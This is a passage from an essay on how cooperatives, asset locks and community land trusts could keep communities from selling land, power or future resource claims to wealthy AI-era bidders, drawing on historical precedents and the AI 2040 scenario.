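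In the early 1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because private companies did not think it worth running lines to scattered farms. In 1935 President Roosevelt created the Rural Electrification Administration, which made low-interest loans to cooperatives that farmers formed to build their own lines. By the early 1950s about nine farms in ten had power. This example is relevant to the danger of neglect because customers whom no company wanted to serve managed to serve themselves. However, they depended on federal loans and on manufacturers willing to sell them poles, wire and transformers.

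Nearly 900 electric cooperatives serve about 42 million people across more than half of the country's land area. The households they serve paid an average of 13 or 14 cents a kilowatt-hour in 2023, compared with a national average of 16. That is impressive for companies with only about eight customers per mile of line, a quarter as many as investor-owned companies have. But cooperatives benefit from cheap federal loans, tax exemptions and priority access to power from federal dams, and many operate in states where electricity is cheap anyway.

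Cooperative members often pay little attention to what they own. A 2016 survey by the Institute for Local Self-Reliance found that fewer than a tenth of members voted in board elections at about seven in ten cooperatives. In 2010 a Texas jury convicted the former general manager of Pedernales, the largest electric cooperative in the country, of theft and misuse of its money. Members had sued before prosecutors acted, so ownership did eventually give them a way to respond.

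Most of these cooperatives own power lines but few power stations. They buy electricity from larger cooperatives under contracts that can run for decades. Kit Carson Electric Cooperative in New Mexico had to pay $37 million in 2016 to leave one. A town that wanted a productive reserve of energy would need to own generators as well as the grid.

AI could also weaken the second of Hansmann's conditions, that customers want the same thing. Data centres already buy most of the electricity that the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative sells, so they would outvote households if votes followed consumption. If each member has one vote, households can still outvote the data centres, but a cooperative that has borrowed to build lines for one huge customer cannot easily refuse its requests.

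### How members sell, and how to stop them

Members of a cooperative that has built up valuable assets have a financial reason to end the cooperative. In the 1990s several British building societies, which were lenders owned by their savers and borrowers, became ordinary companies and gave their members shares. Halifax alone gave shares to more than 7 million people in 1997, and speculators opened accounts at other societies hoping for a similar windfall. By the end of 2008 none of the societies that had given up member ownership was still an independent company. In 2002 wheat growers in North Dakota and nearby states also turned their pasta cooperative, Dakota Growers, into a shareholder company, and in 2010 the Canadian grain company Viterra bought it for about $240 million.

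Older members often have the most to gain from a sale. Suppose a cooperative farm gives each member grain worth $810 a year for life, and nothing to her heirs. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, membership is worth about $6,300 to an older member who expects ten more years of grain, and about $15,300 to a young member who expects sixty. The older member would vote for an offer of $10,000 a head and the young member would vote against it, but both would accept $40,500.

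The law can remove the temptation to sell by denying members the proceeds. Under an asset lock, a cooperative that closes or sells its assets must pass what remains to another body with the same restriction. British community benefit societies can adopt such a lock, and Italian cooperatives have long kept reserves that members may not divide. If a town of 1,000 people owned its grain land on these terms and sold it for $40,500 per resident, the $40.5 million would go to another community's farm, and the residents would lose their grain without receiving any of the money.

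Nationwide, the largest British building society, protected itself in a similar way. Since November 1997 its new members have had to promise to charity any windfall they would receive if the society became a company. Legislatures can also weaken these protections. In 2016 Italy let some of its larger cooperative banks become ordinary companies if they paid the state a fifth of their reserves.

A community land trust keeps its land permanently and leases it, typically for 99 years, to people who own the houses or farm buildings on it. A leaseholder who moves away can sell her building, but a formula limits the price. Leaseholders usually choose a third of the board, other local people choose another third, and the remaining members represent the wider public. Leaseholders who would profit from a sale of the land therefore cannot approve one alone.

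The first such trust in the United States was New Communities, a farm in Georgia that Black civil rights campaigners founded in 1969. They bought about 5,700 acres. After years of drought they needed credit, but the federal farm lending agency refused or delayed it. The land was security for the trust's debts, so lenders foreclosed, and by 1985 the trust had lost all of it, although nobody there had voted to sell. In 2009 the trust won about $12 million from the government over the agency's discrimination.

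The Scottish island of Eigg has done better. Its hundred or so residents bought it in 1997 through a trust that they run with the regional council and a wildlife charity, and donors paid most of the price. Since 2008 the islanders have had their own electricity grid, which runs mainly on water, wind and sunlight. Each house may draw no more than 5 kilowatts at a time so that there is enough for everyone. The island still imports much of its food, and it keeps diesel generators for weeks with little wind or rain.

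### Whether people would sell a galaxy

*AI 2040*, a scenario in which preserves cover most of the Earth, raises the question of whether people would sell on a much larger scale. In its epilogue, people receive claims to resources in space and may trade them for assets on Earth. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project kept this out of the main text because it feared that galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. Some people in the epilogue buy other people's galaxies, and pre-AGI inequality becomes permanent, although even the poorest are rich by today's standards.

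*Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, a post on LessWrong, argues that nobody should be able to sell these claims, pledge them, or lease them for a thousand years. A house a thousandth the size of someone else's mansion may be big enough for anyone, but the post's author expects people in that future to turn energy into extra years of life. A person with one galaxy would then live roughly a thousandth as long as a person with a thousand. The same reasoning applies more plainly to food and water on Earth, since people who sell theirs may soon die.

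The post compares the epilogue's plan to Russia in the 1990s, where citizens received vouchers for shares in state companies. Many sold them cheaply because inflation had just destroyed their savings and they badly needed cash. A ban on selling vouchers would have prevented only part of what followed, because some of the most valuable oil and metal companies passed to a few bankers in 1995, when the government pledged its own shares as collateral for loans.

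As with the allotted plots, people who need cash are the most likely to sell, so a reserve is safer if its owners already have an income when the offers come. One reader of *AI 2040* doubted that many people would sell, because all the money on Earth could buy only a small minority of the claims. That is true only if sellers insist on a high price. With $50 trillion, rich buyers could offer half the world's people about $12,200 each, which is twelve years' income for somebody who lives on $1,000 a year. But in the scenario, a citizen's dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035. By then $12,200 is less than three days' income, and buyers would have to offer far more.

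The scenario also discusses a waiting period before anyone may sell, though it describes even that as somewhat paternalistic. The Dawes Act's 25-year waiting period delayed the losses but did not prevent them. Alaska is a better precedent. In 1971 Congress settled Alaska Natives' land claims by giving them 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion through corporations whose shares they could not sell for 20 years. As the end of the ban approached, many feared that outsiders would take over the corporations and their land, and Congress extended the ban indefinitely but let each corporation's shareholders vote to end it. None of the twelve regional corporations has done so.

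The post's other proposal is to hand out only part of space now and leave the rest for later generations. A land trust can do this on Earth by leasing each plot to a new family when the previous lease ends, which also keeps a plot from ending up with 81 heirs. All of these arguments assume that property law survives. It may, according to a reply to *On Owning Galaxies*, because developers will probably keep telling their systems to obey national law.

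For a town that expects rich AI bidders, a land trust looks safer than separate household plots or an ordinary cooperative. The trust should own its fields and wells free of debt, with an asset lock and some trustees from outside the town. Households could farm the plots on leases that allow only food production, and live on income from shares in ordinary years. The state would still have to secure the water and exempt the land from taxes based on what an AI firm would pay for it.

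A bidder that could not buy the fields might spend its money trying to change the law. It could promise each of the 1,000 residents $40,500 if parliament repealed the lock, and they might campaign for repeal. A constitutional rule like New York's would at least require the bidder to win over two legislatures and voters across the state, most of whom would get nothing from the sale.
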